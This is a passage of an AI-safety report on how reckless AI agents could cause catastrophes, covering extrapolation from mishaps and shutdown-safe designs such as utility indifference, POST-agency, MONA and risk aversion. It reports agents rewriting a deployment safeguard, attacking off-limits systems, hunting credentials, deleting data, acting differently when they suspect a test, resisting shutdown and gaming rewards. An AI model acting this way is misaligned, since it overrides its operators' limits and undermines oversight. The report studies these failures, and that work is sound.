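RobertM's *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* objects that the measure has little to do with whether a system is dangerous. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent even though it rarely fails, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also accuses the Hot Mess paper of emphasising the results that support its thesis, since coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments that tested this. For example, the errors of larger Gemma 3 models were more consistent on four of the five groups of questions.

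Another objection is that a scheming model might behave well during testing, so its few errors would look random. The researchers reply in the comments that a schemer's failures would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people did not want. That is true once the model stops pretending, but it might never stop during a test.

The researchers conceded that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. They revised the blog summary and clarified that they had measured only the make-up of errors. They still regard the finding about long tasks as very robust.

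*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also questions that finding. For many questions, a long chain of reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. The comparison between attempts at the same question cannot rule this out.

The risk of a reckless catastrophe depends more on how often an agent makes dangerous errors than on the share of them that are incoherent. Suppose a grid controller behaves soundly except on a random 1 per cent of days, when it ignores the damage and overloads its lines. If each of those days brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapse, the chance of a collapse is about 0.4 per cent a year, compared with 31 per cent for a controller that overloads the lines every day. But if 275 grids had controllers like this first one, there would be about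 one collapse a year on average. A more capable model might have so few bad days that this risk became negligible, even if all its remaining errors were incoherent.

Incoherence would probably do more to prevent a takeover than an accident. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* quotes Sohl-Dickstein's suggestion that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent that kept changing its mind would struggle to complete a 20-step plan against human opposition, but it could still cause an accident with a single action, such as opening the wrong valve.

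### Building a successor it cannot control

An agent could also cause a catastrophe by creating another AI system. Suppose a company tells a research agent to produce a model that scores higher on a set of tests by Friday. The agent trains a much more capable model without finding out what goals it has learned, and the new model seizes power. The disaster is a takeover, but the agent that trained the model was not seeking power and was only trying to meet a deadline.

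The competence objection has some force here. An agent with long-term goals has the same reason as people to fear a powerful successor whose goals differ from its own. If it understood the danger, it might refuse to build one, or at least wait until it knew how to control it. But the research agent in this example has no goals beyond Friday, and nothing the successor does later affects its score.

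Foresight may also fail because, as with Castle Bravo, developers can know enough to build a capable model without being able to predict reliably what it will do, including which goals it will learn. Loosemore is more hopeful about AI systems that can modify themselves. He expects that an AI that found a contradiction between its goal and its designers' intentions would make itself safe. The AI would have to want to do this and know how, and a hurried research agent might lack both the desire and the knowledge.

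Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power and usually weeks, so people would have more time to intervene than in a cascading blackout. A developer could require human approval before any agent starts a large training run. But the people approving it might be working to the same deadline as the agent.

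## Can today's mishaps be extrapolated to catastrophes?

No reckless AI agent is known to have caused a catastrophe, so an estimate of the risk has to start from smaller accidents, such as the deleted databases and break-ins of 2025 and 2026. One way to get from these to a disaster is to multiply four quantities:

expected catastrophes per year = N × a × r × q

Here N is the number of runs agents carry out in a year, a is the share of those runs in which the agent has access to something dangerous, r is the chance that such a run includes a destructive action, and q is the chance that the action causes a catastrophe.

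Suppose agents carry out a billion runs a year, 1 in 1,000 runs gives the agent dangerous access, and 1 in 10,000 of those includes a destructive action. That makes 100 destructive actions a year. If one in a million of these becomes a catastrophe, we should expect a catastrophe every 10,000 years. If one in a thousand does, we should expect one every ten years. The record of mishaps would probably look much the same in both cases for the first few years.

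### More agents, longer tasks and wider permissions

The number of runs is growing quickly. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the number of people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

Longer tasks raise r because each run contains more actions. If each action had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being destructive, a run of 100 actions would have a 0.1 per cent chance of including a destructive one, and a run of 10,000 would have a 9.5 per cent chance.

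The best-known measure of task length is METR's time horizon. A model's 50 per cent horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that METR predicts the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that these horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, but predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

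A model's time horizon is only loosely connected to its risk of causing an accident. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works unattended, and that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks. METR does not publish a horizon for 99 per cent success, because that would require many more tasks. Failures in these tests are also usually harmless, so a model with a long horizon could have a high or low r.

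In practice, most agents still work in short bursts. Anthropic found that Claude Code typically runs for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. But the longest 0.1 per cent of these runs lengthened from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before shortening somewhat.

People also give agents more freedom as they get used to them. New users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users still supervise it to some extent, and they interrupt it more often than new users do, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude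 Code* (2026).

Most of what agents do is not dangerous. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 actions that agents took through its public interface for software developers. Only 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. About 80 per cent of the actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved in some way. The riskier groups of actions included moving containers of metallic sodium in a laboratory, though some of these may have been simulations. The figures cover only Anthropic's models, and the company could not check the classifications by hand.

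Human approval may not add much protection. In another study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands overall, about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a second AI system screens each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic was also testing its own product. But if real reviewers did no better, requiring their approval would reduce r by only about a seventh.

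Estimates of r vary widely. In the 2026 tests, rates of unsanctioned behaviour ranged from 0.004 per cent of runs to over 90 per cent of agents, depending on the setting. Counts of accidents do not help much in estimating r. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a research page from the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but the number of uneventful runs is unknown, as it is for the deleted databases.

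A more promising approach is to forecast rare behaviour from a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query will produce a given bad behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so they can extend the trend to larger sets of queries. Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. This could improve estimates of r, but not of how much damage the behaviour would do.

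### What a clean record proves

A million runs without a catastrophe may sound reassuring, but they leave room for thousands of catastrophes in a billion runs. If the chance of a catastrophe is p on each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce a clean record at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. After a million clean runs, the 95 per cent upper bound is therefore about 3 in a million, or 3,000 catastrophes in a billion runs. The true rate could also be zero. To bring the bound down to one catastrophe in a billion runs, the agents would need a clean record of about 3 billion.

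Medical researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for side effects that did not occur in any of a drug's trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The evidence on AI agents is weak on this point, since two of the organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed the break-ins.

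The rule assumes that the runs are independent. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* calculates the bound for children who received a dental treatment several times. A child who tolerates the treatment once may always tolerate it, so the paper considers three levels of correlation between a child's responses, from none to complete. If the correlation is complete, ten treatments of one child provide no more evidence than one. Similarly, a million runs might consist of 10,000 situations that agents met 100 times each. If the agents always acted alike in the same situation, the bound would rise from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000.

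The future runs also have to resemble the past ones. If agents that could only read a power grid's data completed a million clean runs, an electricity company would learn very little about agents that could change the settings of its protective relays.

### How much the tail matters

The last quantity, q, depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Many natural and social phenomena, including earthquakes and wars, roughly follow a power law, in which

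P(loss > x) = (x₀ / x)ᵇ

where x₀ is the smallest loss counted and b is an exponent. A low b means a heavy tail, in which huge losses are only moderately rarer than small ones. Suppose that the 100 destructive actions a year in the earlier example each cost at least $1 million. The time until one of them costs $100 billion then depends almost entirely on b.

| Exponent b | How many times rarer a loss 1,000 times larger is | Average wait for a $100 billion loss |
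|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 3 years |
| 0.74 | 166 | 50 years |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 years |
| 2 | 1 million | 100 million years |

Nobody seems to have published a distribution of damage by AI agents, but researchers have fitted power laws to losses from computer attacks and failures. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) searched insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events that had hit several organisations at once. They found more than 150, including the CrowdStrike outage. They ranked the events by number of victims because insurance payments do not measure the full economic damage. Their best-fitting power law has an exponent of 0.74, so an event with ten times as many victims is about 5.5 times rarer.

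*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found a similar exponent, 0.7 ± 0.1, for the number of people whose identities were lost in each data breach. At 0.7, a breach 1,000 times larger is about 126 times rarer, and the uncertainty in the exponent gives a range of 63 to 251.

An exponent below 1 means the largest events account for most of the total damage. In Henderson and colleagues' fit, losses ten times larger happen only 5.5 times less often, so each tenfold step up in size adds almost twice as much damage as the step below. If damage by agents followed the same pattern, the average over a few years of small mishaps would be misleadingly low.

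Henderson and colleagues extended their fit to events larger than any in their data. They estimate that a loss of about $200 billion, a catastrophe by this report's definition, happens once every 206 years on average. The estimate has a standard deviation of 621 years. Their method also predicts a loss ten times the largest in their data about every 28 years, but by one comparison the historical record contains nine such losses in 28 years. They still consider their prediction plausible because 82 per cent of the recorded losses date from 1998 to 2004.

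The tail may not be a power law, because a lognormal distribution, in which very large losses are much rarer, fitted the claims about as well. The extrapolation also assumes that small and large events follow a single distribution, which is the point in dispute for deleted files and disasters.

### Do small accidents predict large ones?

Two recent cases support extrapolating from today's mishaps to catastrophes. A law professor at the University of Chicago asked Claude to update the page numbers in some lecture notes, and it deleted a year's notes and his current syllabus. He recovered them from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* describes a Swedish production company that lost the finished edit of a whole series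 weeks before broadcast. A newspaper's sources blamed an AI agent. The broadcaster blamed human factors and a failed backup system, though it did not rule out that AI was involved.

If an agent did delete the series, the two accidents differed mainly in whether the backup worked. The same careless act can be trivial or serious depending on the circumstances. Minor mishaps would then be a fair guide to how often agents will act carelessly where the consequences are worse.

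Safety engineers have argued about this kind of extrapolation for almost a century. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich published a study of accidents in about 1,500 organisations. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, he introduced the idea of a non-injury accident, an unintended event that damages property and could have hurt someone but did not. Heinrich's best-known ratio is 300 non-injury accidents and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. People usually draw it as a triangle or pyramid with the major injury at the top.

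Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, identify two claims in the theory that grew out of this work, that minor and severe accidents occur in a triangular ratio and that they have similar causes. Extrapolation needs both, because a stable ratio would let us calculate the number of disasters from the number of mishaps, and similar causes would give us reason to expect the ratio to hold as agents take on new work.

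Yorio and Moore tested the theory on records from more than 25,000 workplaces. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a later paper on mining, concludes with significant caveats that less severe incidents at a mine can predict deaths there in a later year. Both papers draw on records from American mines, so they are not independent confirmations. Predicting deaths from less severe incidents also doesn't show that the two have the same causes. Bad management at a mine might lead to minor injuries in one way and deaths in another.

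Some practical evidence also goes against the theory. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* quotes Taubitz, a former global safety director of General Motors. In the late 1980s, he and his colleagues noticed that the hazards killing workers had nothing to do with the sprains and strains that filled the accident reports. Senior managers believed that reducing minor injuries would eliminate deaths, and Taubitz found this belief a "huge barrier" to getting attention for the fatal hazards.

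For AI agents, this suggests counting only mishaps that share a mechanism with the disaster in question. An agent mistyping a file name is little evidence about whether an agent might overload a power grid. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a closer match. In a simulated task, a user asked Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship model, to deploy an emergency change from unreviewed code. A safeguard blocked the deployment, so Astra rewrote the safeguard to allow an exception. An agent that raised the threshold at which a power grid's protective relay trips would be doing much the same thing.

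Near misses can also provide this kind of evidence. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode's screening stopped it. In Heinrich's terms this was a non-injury accident, but it would have been expensive if the screening had failed.

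Even if large disasters share a mechanism with small mishaps, they usually need further causes. A careless command causes a blackout only if the grid has too little spare capacity and the operators respond too late. Companies are also likely to give agents fewer permissions where mistakes could kill people, provided they recognise the danger beforehand. Both factors make q smaller than one would estimate from the record of deleted files.

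Large events also provoke reactions that small ones do not. Henderson and colleagues point out that when news of the NotPetya malware spread in 2017, companies it had not yet reached switched off their computers. Reactions like this could make the worst losses rarer than a power law implies. However, they take time, and may come too late in an event as fast as the Iberian blackout, which took 90 seconds.

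### Have the mishaps served as warnings?

People can also learn from small failures before a large one happens, which would make past rates a poor guide to future ones. After the 2025 deletion of Lemkin's database, for example, Replit separated development databases from live ones. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for training and testing after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It now monitors every run in which Astra uses tools, and alerts staff who can stop the run. A new version must also pass tests of its behaviour before employees can use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI took some of these measures because of Astra's hacking ability as well as the attack.

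Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026 and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its other apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although its study suggests that people would often approve a dangerous change.

According to *DI agentai išjungė saugumo stebėseną*, an article on the Lithuanian news site tv3.lt, the incidents led to loud calls in the United States and abroad for stricter oversight of AI development, but President Trump urged the industry to supervise itself.

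Astra misbehaved less often than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, at least in OpenAI's own tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive action in simulated office work, without instructions on when to ask for approval | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Any unintended outcome in the same work, with those instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Working around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
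| Attacking an off-limits system during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Coding task flagged for serious misbehaviour | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI wrote the test of warnings after it had finished training Astra, so the model could not have been trained on it. But a test with no failures does not rule out a low failure rate. By the rule of three, no failures in 500 trials, for example, would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. OpenAI also warns that a zero in the hacking test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world.

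The coding figures come from 54,218 past tasks that OpenAI repeated with each model in a simulated setting. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of these tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol, so it might have behaved better because it knew. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. However, Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol did.

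OpenAI also reports an outside test in which serious failures remained. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where the internet seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

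Astra also often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and AISI has not yet established how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the result is weaker evidence of how it would act in the real world. But a model can be wrong about whether it is in a simulation, as Mythos 5 was when it published its malicious package.

Growing use can also offset a lower rate of mishaps. Astra had 53 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol in the coding simulation, but it would produce as many in total if it ran about 2.1 times as many tasks. The number of people using Claude Code doubled in roughly six weeks.

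## Do designs that curb power-seeking make agents more reckless?

Some designs that make an agent less likely to seek power also remove one of its reasons to be careful. An agent that values its own future has a reason to resist being switched off. It also has a reason to avoid wrecking the equipment it runs on or alarming people so much that they switch it off. An agent designed not to care about its future may lack both reasons.

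Suppose an agent earns 1 point a day and expects to run for another 1,000 days. A 10 per cent chance of shutdown then lowers its expected total by about 100 points. It will turn down an extra 5 points today if earning them carries that risk, but it will also give up as many as 100 points to prevent people from creating the same risk. If it placed no value on its future, it would take the 5 points and give up nothing to prevent the risk.

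Designers have good reason to worry that agents will resist shutdown. Leading models have already done so in toy tests, according to *towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, a forum post about training agents to accept shutdown. How much less careful agents become when designers prevent this resistance depends on the design.

### Compensating an agent for shutdown

Utility indifference gives an agent exact compensation for being switched off, so that it gains nothing by preventing this. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analysed a version of this technique, which their co-author Stuart Armstrong had introduced. Their agent acts once, people either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Its score U combines a normal goal, N, with a goal of shutting down safely, S:

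U = N if nobody presses the button

U = S + f(a) if somebody does

Here a is the agent's first action, and f(a) is the compensation:

f(a) = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a]

E means expected value. The second term of f(a) cancels the expected value of S, so the agent expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. It will not give up even a little expected score to change the chance of a press. If someone does press the button, the agent shuts down, because f(a) is already fixed and only S still depends on what it does.

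The same cancellation removes any reason for the agent to keep the shutdown mechanism working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machinery stop when somebody presses the shutdown button, but this would set the project back slightly. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Machinery that stops on command | Machinery that nobody can stop |
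|---|---|---|
| Normal score, N, if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score, S, if somebody does | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Compensation, f(a) | 99 | 1,000,100 |
| Total score if somebody presses the button | 99 | 100 |

The agent prefers the machinery that nobody can stop, because it scores one point more in either case. A larger penalty for unstoppable machinery would only increase the compensation. The agent therefore leaves out a safety feature that lowers its score even slightly, although it isn't trying to escape control. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the gain and however large the penalty. They report that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure.

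A utility-indifferent agent may also take wild gambles, because it plans as if the shutdown button will stay unpressed. In one example, the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10.

People can take the place of the arm, and the more reliably they respond to a disaster, the less a utility-indifferent agent does to avoid it. The sound grid controller normally refuses to accept an expected loss of $200 million to save $1 million a day. But if its operators were certain to press the button after a collapse, any day without a press would be a day without a collapse. A utility-indifferent controller would therefore count the expected loss as zero and overload the lines. It would still overload them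 if the operators failed to press the button after one collapse in 300, because it would count the expected loss as only about $670,000.

Soares and colleagues suggest that this second problem might be solved if the agent asked what would have happened had people left the button alone, instead of treating an unpressed button as evidence of good luck. The agent would then take the collapse into account, because leaving the button alone does not undo it. The researchers consider the neglect of shutdown mechanisms harder to fix, since it follows from requiring the agent to pursue its normal goal exactly as before until somebody presses the button.

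### Agents that do not mind when shutdown comes

A more recent proposal changes which outcomes an agent compares. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls a possible "life" of an agent a trajectory and measures its length by the number of steps before shutdown. He wants agents to have what he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST):

1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
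2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. For example, an agent that wants paperclips might prefer a two-step life with 600 paperclips to one with 6, but have no preference between either of these and a one-step life with 5. No ordinary score can represent this pattern, because the one-step life would need the same score as both two-step lives, whose scores must differ.

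Thornley argues that this would not make the agent resist shutdown at random, because a competent agent is never certain when shutdown will come, so each of its options carries some chance of every length. He proves that, under further conditions he expects competent agents to meet, a POST agent is neutral, meaning that it never gives up anything to make one length more likely than another.

In his example, an agent can allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to resist it. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90 per cent chance of a short life, in which it makes 1 paperclip, and a 10 per cent chance of a long life, in which it makes 3, for an average of 1.2. If it resists, it has a 10 per cent chance of a short life, in which it makes none, and a 90 per cent chance of a long life, in which it makes 2, for an average of 1.8. An ordinary maximiser resists because the average is higher. A neutral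 agent compares short lives only with short lives and long lives only with long lives, so it allows shutdown, which gives it one more paperclip in either case.

The same reasoning can make a neutral agent reckless. Suppose overloading a grid's lines earns the controller an extra point but alarms its operators so much that they will probably switch it off.

| | Staying within limits | Overloading the lines |
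|---|---|---|
| Total score if shutdown comes after step 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total score if shutdown comes after step 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Chance that shutdown comes after step 1 | 10% | 90% |
| Average score | 5.7 | 4.3 |

An ordinary maximiser keeps the lines within their limits to avoid being shut down. The threat of shutdown does not deter an agent that is neutral about when it is shut down. It overloads the lines because doing so scores higher for any given length of time it runs.

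A neutral agent still has a reason to protect things it will need later. Suppose overloading ruins the equipment, so the controller earns 4 points at the first step and nothing at the second. Overloading is then better only if the controller's life is short. Thornley settles such cases with a stronger condition, Neutrality+, which has the agent add up its expected utility for each length and ignore how likely each length is. If a point counts equally at every length, staying within the limits gives 3 points for the short life plus 6 for the long one, or 9 in total, while overloading gives 4 + 4 = 8, so the controller protects the equipment.

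Thornley compares a neutral agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment. That person might take up free climbing, but would still save for old age. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful because they can make long-term investments.

The closest Thornley comes to describing a reckless accident in the main part of his argument is a case he calls Paperclip Factory. An agent builds a factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. Thornley considers this a minor problem because the agent isn't trying to block the button. He recommends having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. This should work if the ways are independent, but a blackout could disable several at once, for example by cutting off both the operators' computers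 and their telephones.

A neutral agent also has no reason to repair a broken off switch, because the repair would use resources and only affect when the agent is shut down. Soares and colleagues wanted agents to repair broken switches, or at least to report them. Thornley deliberately aims only for agents that don't resist shutdown. He presents his proposal as a third line of defence, in case developers can neither make agents want what people want nor give them a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

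Researchers have trained simple agents to behave neutrally by rewarding them less for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, while preventing them from observing or remembering their earlier choices. For example, if each repeat of a length earns 10 per cent less than the one before, an agent that could otherwise earn 1 point a round would get about 6.5 points over ten rounds by always choosing the long trajectory. It would get about 8.0 on average by choosing between long and short at random.

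*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in which agents move around a grid collecting coins and can press a button that extends the game. The researchers measured neutrality, which is highest when an agent is equally likely to bring about each available game length, and usefulness, which compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in that time. The agents scored close to the maximum on both. Neither measure covers damage to the surroundings, so the experiments do not test whether neutrality makes agents reckless.

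### Short planning horizons

Designers can also discourage power-seeking by making an agent short-sighted. Acquiring power usually requires giving something up now for a later benefit, so an agent that cares little about the future has less reason to seek power, but also less reason to preserve anything.

Suppose an agent can exhaust a resource and earn 10 points now, or use it sustainably and earn 2 points at every step from now on. Many agents multiply the value of each step by a discount factor, γ, once for every step they have to wait. The lasting stream is then worth

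2 + 2γ + 2γ² + … = 2 / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the resource is worth 20, so the agent keeps it. With a discount factor of 0.5, keeping it is worth 4, so the agent exhausts it. The agent's choice switches at 0.8, where both options are worth 10.

Now add a third option, a bid for power that earns nothing for 20 steps and 100 points a step after that.

| Discount factor | Exhausting the resource | Keeping the resource | Bidding for power | Best option |
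|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 122 | Bid for power |
| 0.82 | 10 | 11.1 | 10.5 | Keep the resource |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 0.0002 | Exhaust the resource |

With these numbers, the agent keeps the resource and does not seek power only if its discount factor is between 0.8 and about 0.82. The range would be wider if power took longer to acquire or brought less reward, but designers would rarely know the numbers in advance.

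A short horizon also makes an agent care less about harm to other people that takes time to appear. If an agent counts immediate harm as a loss of 1,000 points, the same harm ten steps away counts as a loss of 349 points with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, and about 1 point with a factor of 0.5. With the lower factor, the agent could poison a river for an immediate gain of 2 points if the victims would fall ill ten steps later, even though it would not do so if they fell ill at once.

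### Letting people supply the foresight

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a training method that aims to keep the safety benefits of a short horizon without this blindness. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, train an agent to maximise only

immediate reward + approval

which amounts to a discount factor of zero. The approval is an overseer's judgement, made before seeing the results, of how much the action will help later on. In the resource example, exhausting the resource earns 10 immediately and using it sustainably earns 2. If the overseer values the future stream at 18 and adds this to the score for sustainable use, the agent prefers sustainable use by 20 to 10.

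The method aims to prevent multi-step cheating, in which an agent acts early to set up a reward that it collects later. Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings.

| Task | What ordinary training taught the agent | What MONA taught the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then the program | Wrote simple tests that poor code could pass | Scored lower on its own tests, but wrote better code |
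| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide | Hinted at nationality through the tone of the rewrite | Decided without using nationality |
| Push one block into a hole, watched by a camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in two blocks | Pushed in one block |

The first two settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model, and had only two steps. The third was a simple grid world. Both kinds of agent received the same feedback, so the difference came from how far ahead rewards counted during training.

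The researchers also varied the quality of the foresight in the grid world. When they made the approval less accurate, an agent with a very short horizon often failed at the task. A longer horizon restored its performance, but with a long enough horizon the agent learned to block the camera.

MONA relies on the overseer, rather than the agent, for foresight. If the overseer doesn't know that the resource can run out, both options get the same approval and the agent exhausts the resource. Even if the agent can predict this, the training doesn't reward it for acting on that prediction. Farquhar and colleagues found that approval must also not depend on what actually happens next. When they based approval on the decisions of a second, fixed model, the agent learned to influence those decisions and the cheating returned.

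In another way, MONA should make agents less reckless. It rewards only plans whose value the overseer can see, so training is less likely to produce a strange sequence of actions that nobody has checked for side effects. The drawback is that some strange plans are brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

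The MONA paper warns that MONA does not prevent harm that takes only one step. Designers therefore have to make each step smaller than the smallest action that could be unacceptably dangerous. That may be difficult when an agent can open a dam with a single command.

### Agents that obey without question

Designers could also keep an agent from seeking power by making it do whatever its operators say. But operators make mistakes, and an agent that never questions an order will carry out the mistaken ones too. Knight Capital's engineers, for example, increased their firm's losses with a mistaken repair. A perfectly obedient agent would have carried out that repair faster, even if it could predict the added losses.

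An obedient agent must also recognise who is entitled to give it orders. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face took another agent's "GO" as authorisation. If an agent's only safeguard is to obey its operators, anyone who can imitate them can direct it.

Designers can reduce this danger by building agents that always obey orders to stop but refuse orders to act when they predict serious harm. Corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues use the term, is closer to this, because it requires an agent to tolerate correction but not to carry out every command. Operators would have to accept that such an agent might refuse something they badly want.

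An agent can also cause harm by stopping partway through a task. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it receives a shutdown command halfway through constructing a building. If it immediately drops control of its heavy machinery, it could endanger people nearby. If it first takes down what it has built, parts of the agent may have to keep running for days. Similarly, a controller that stopped while cutting off customers to keep a power grid from collapsing could cause the blackout it was trying to prevent.

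### Agents that avoid risks to themselves

Another proposal is to make agents averse to risking their own resources. An agent with this attitude would take a small, reliable payment for cooperating with people over a long shot at seizing much more. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, a paper that Thornley co-wrote, tested whether training can produce it. They used a standard formula from economics, constant absolute risk aversion:

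u(x) = −e^(−αx)

Here x is the agent's wealth in dollars and α, set to 0.01, controls how strongly it avoids risk. Such an agent values a 50 per cent chance of $100 at about $38, so it would take a certain $40 instead. But it would give up a certain $5 for a 75 per cent chance of $600.

Whether risk aversion makes an agent more careful about harming other people depends on whether the agent pays for the harm. Suppose an agent can overload a power line and earn $100 for certain, or work safely with a 50 per cent chance of earning $250. A risk-neutral agent works safely, because it expects to earn $125. The risk-averse agent values the safe method at only about $61, so it overloads the line. But if an accident would cost the agent $1,000, then by the same formula the risk-averse agent would give up about $314 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of that loss, whereas a risk-neutral agent would give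 up $1. Risk aversion could make an agent very cautious if designers charged it for the damage it caused.

Dhoot and colleagues trained four open models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to follow written descriptions of a risk-averse character. The models became more risk-averse, and their general abilities hardly changed. In the two Gemma models, risk aversion about money carried over strongly to choices about computing time but only weakly to choices about saving lives.

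The same training made all four models favour immediate rewards more, which was its largest consistent side effect. This is a little experimental evidence for the suspected trade-off, since short-sighted agents have less reason to preserve things. But the researchers measured this effect with questions about the models' preferences, not by observing their behaviour. The models' inclination to seek power changed only modestly.

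Some models trained in other ways, using sample answers to multiple-choice questions about gambles, failed more dramatically. When asked to divide a budget freely, they often put all of it into the gamble. Risk aversion that fails when a question's format changes would be a poor safeguard in an unfamiliar emergency.

An agent could also be cautious on its user's behalf. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that although most people avoid risk to some degree, it is not clear that an agent deciding for them should do the same. Even if it should, the user's attitude to risk may cover only the user's own losses, so an agent that carefully protects a farming company's profits could still drain the neighbours' wells.

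### Must a safe agent be a careless one?

An agent can care about other people without caring about its own survival. In the grid controller's formula, the weight on damage, w, is separate from any value the controller puts on staying switched on. Thornley's proposal permits this because it allows almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length. A neutral agent with w = 1 would not overload the lines in the original example, even though it wouldn't mind being switched off. The trade-off is therefore most serious when developers have failed to make an agent care enough about people, which is also when they most need it to accept shutdown.

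Self-interest is not a very good substitute for that concern, because it gives an agent reason to protect only what it depends on or what people will punish it for damaging. A controller that runs in a distant data centre with its own generators has little selfish reason to protect a city's water supply, however much it values its own future. An agent also has no reason to fear punishment for recklessness that people don't notice. Removing self-interest therefore reduces protection most where the agent and the public rely on the same equipment.

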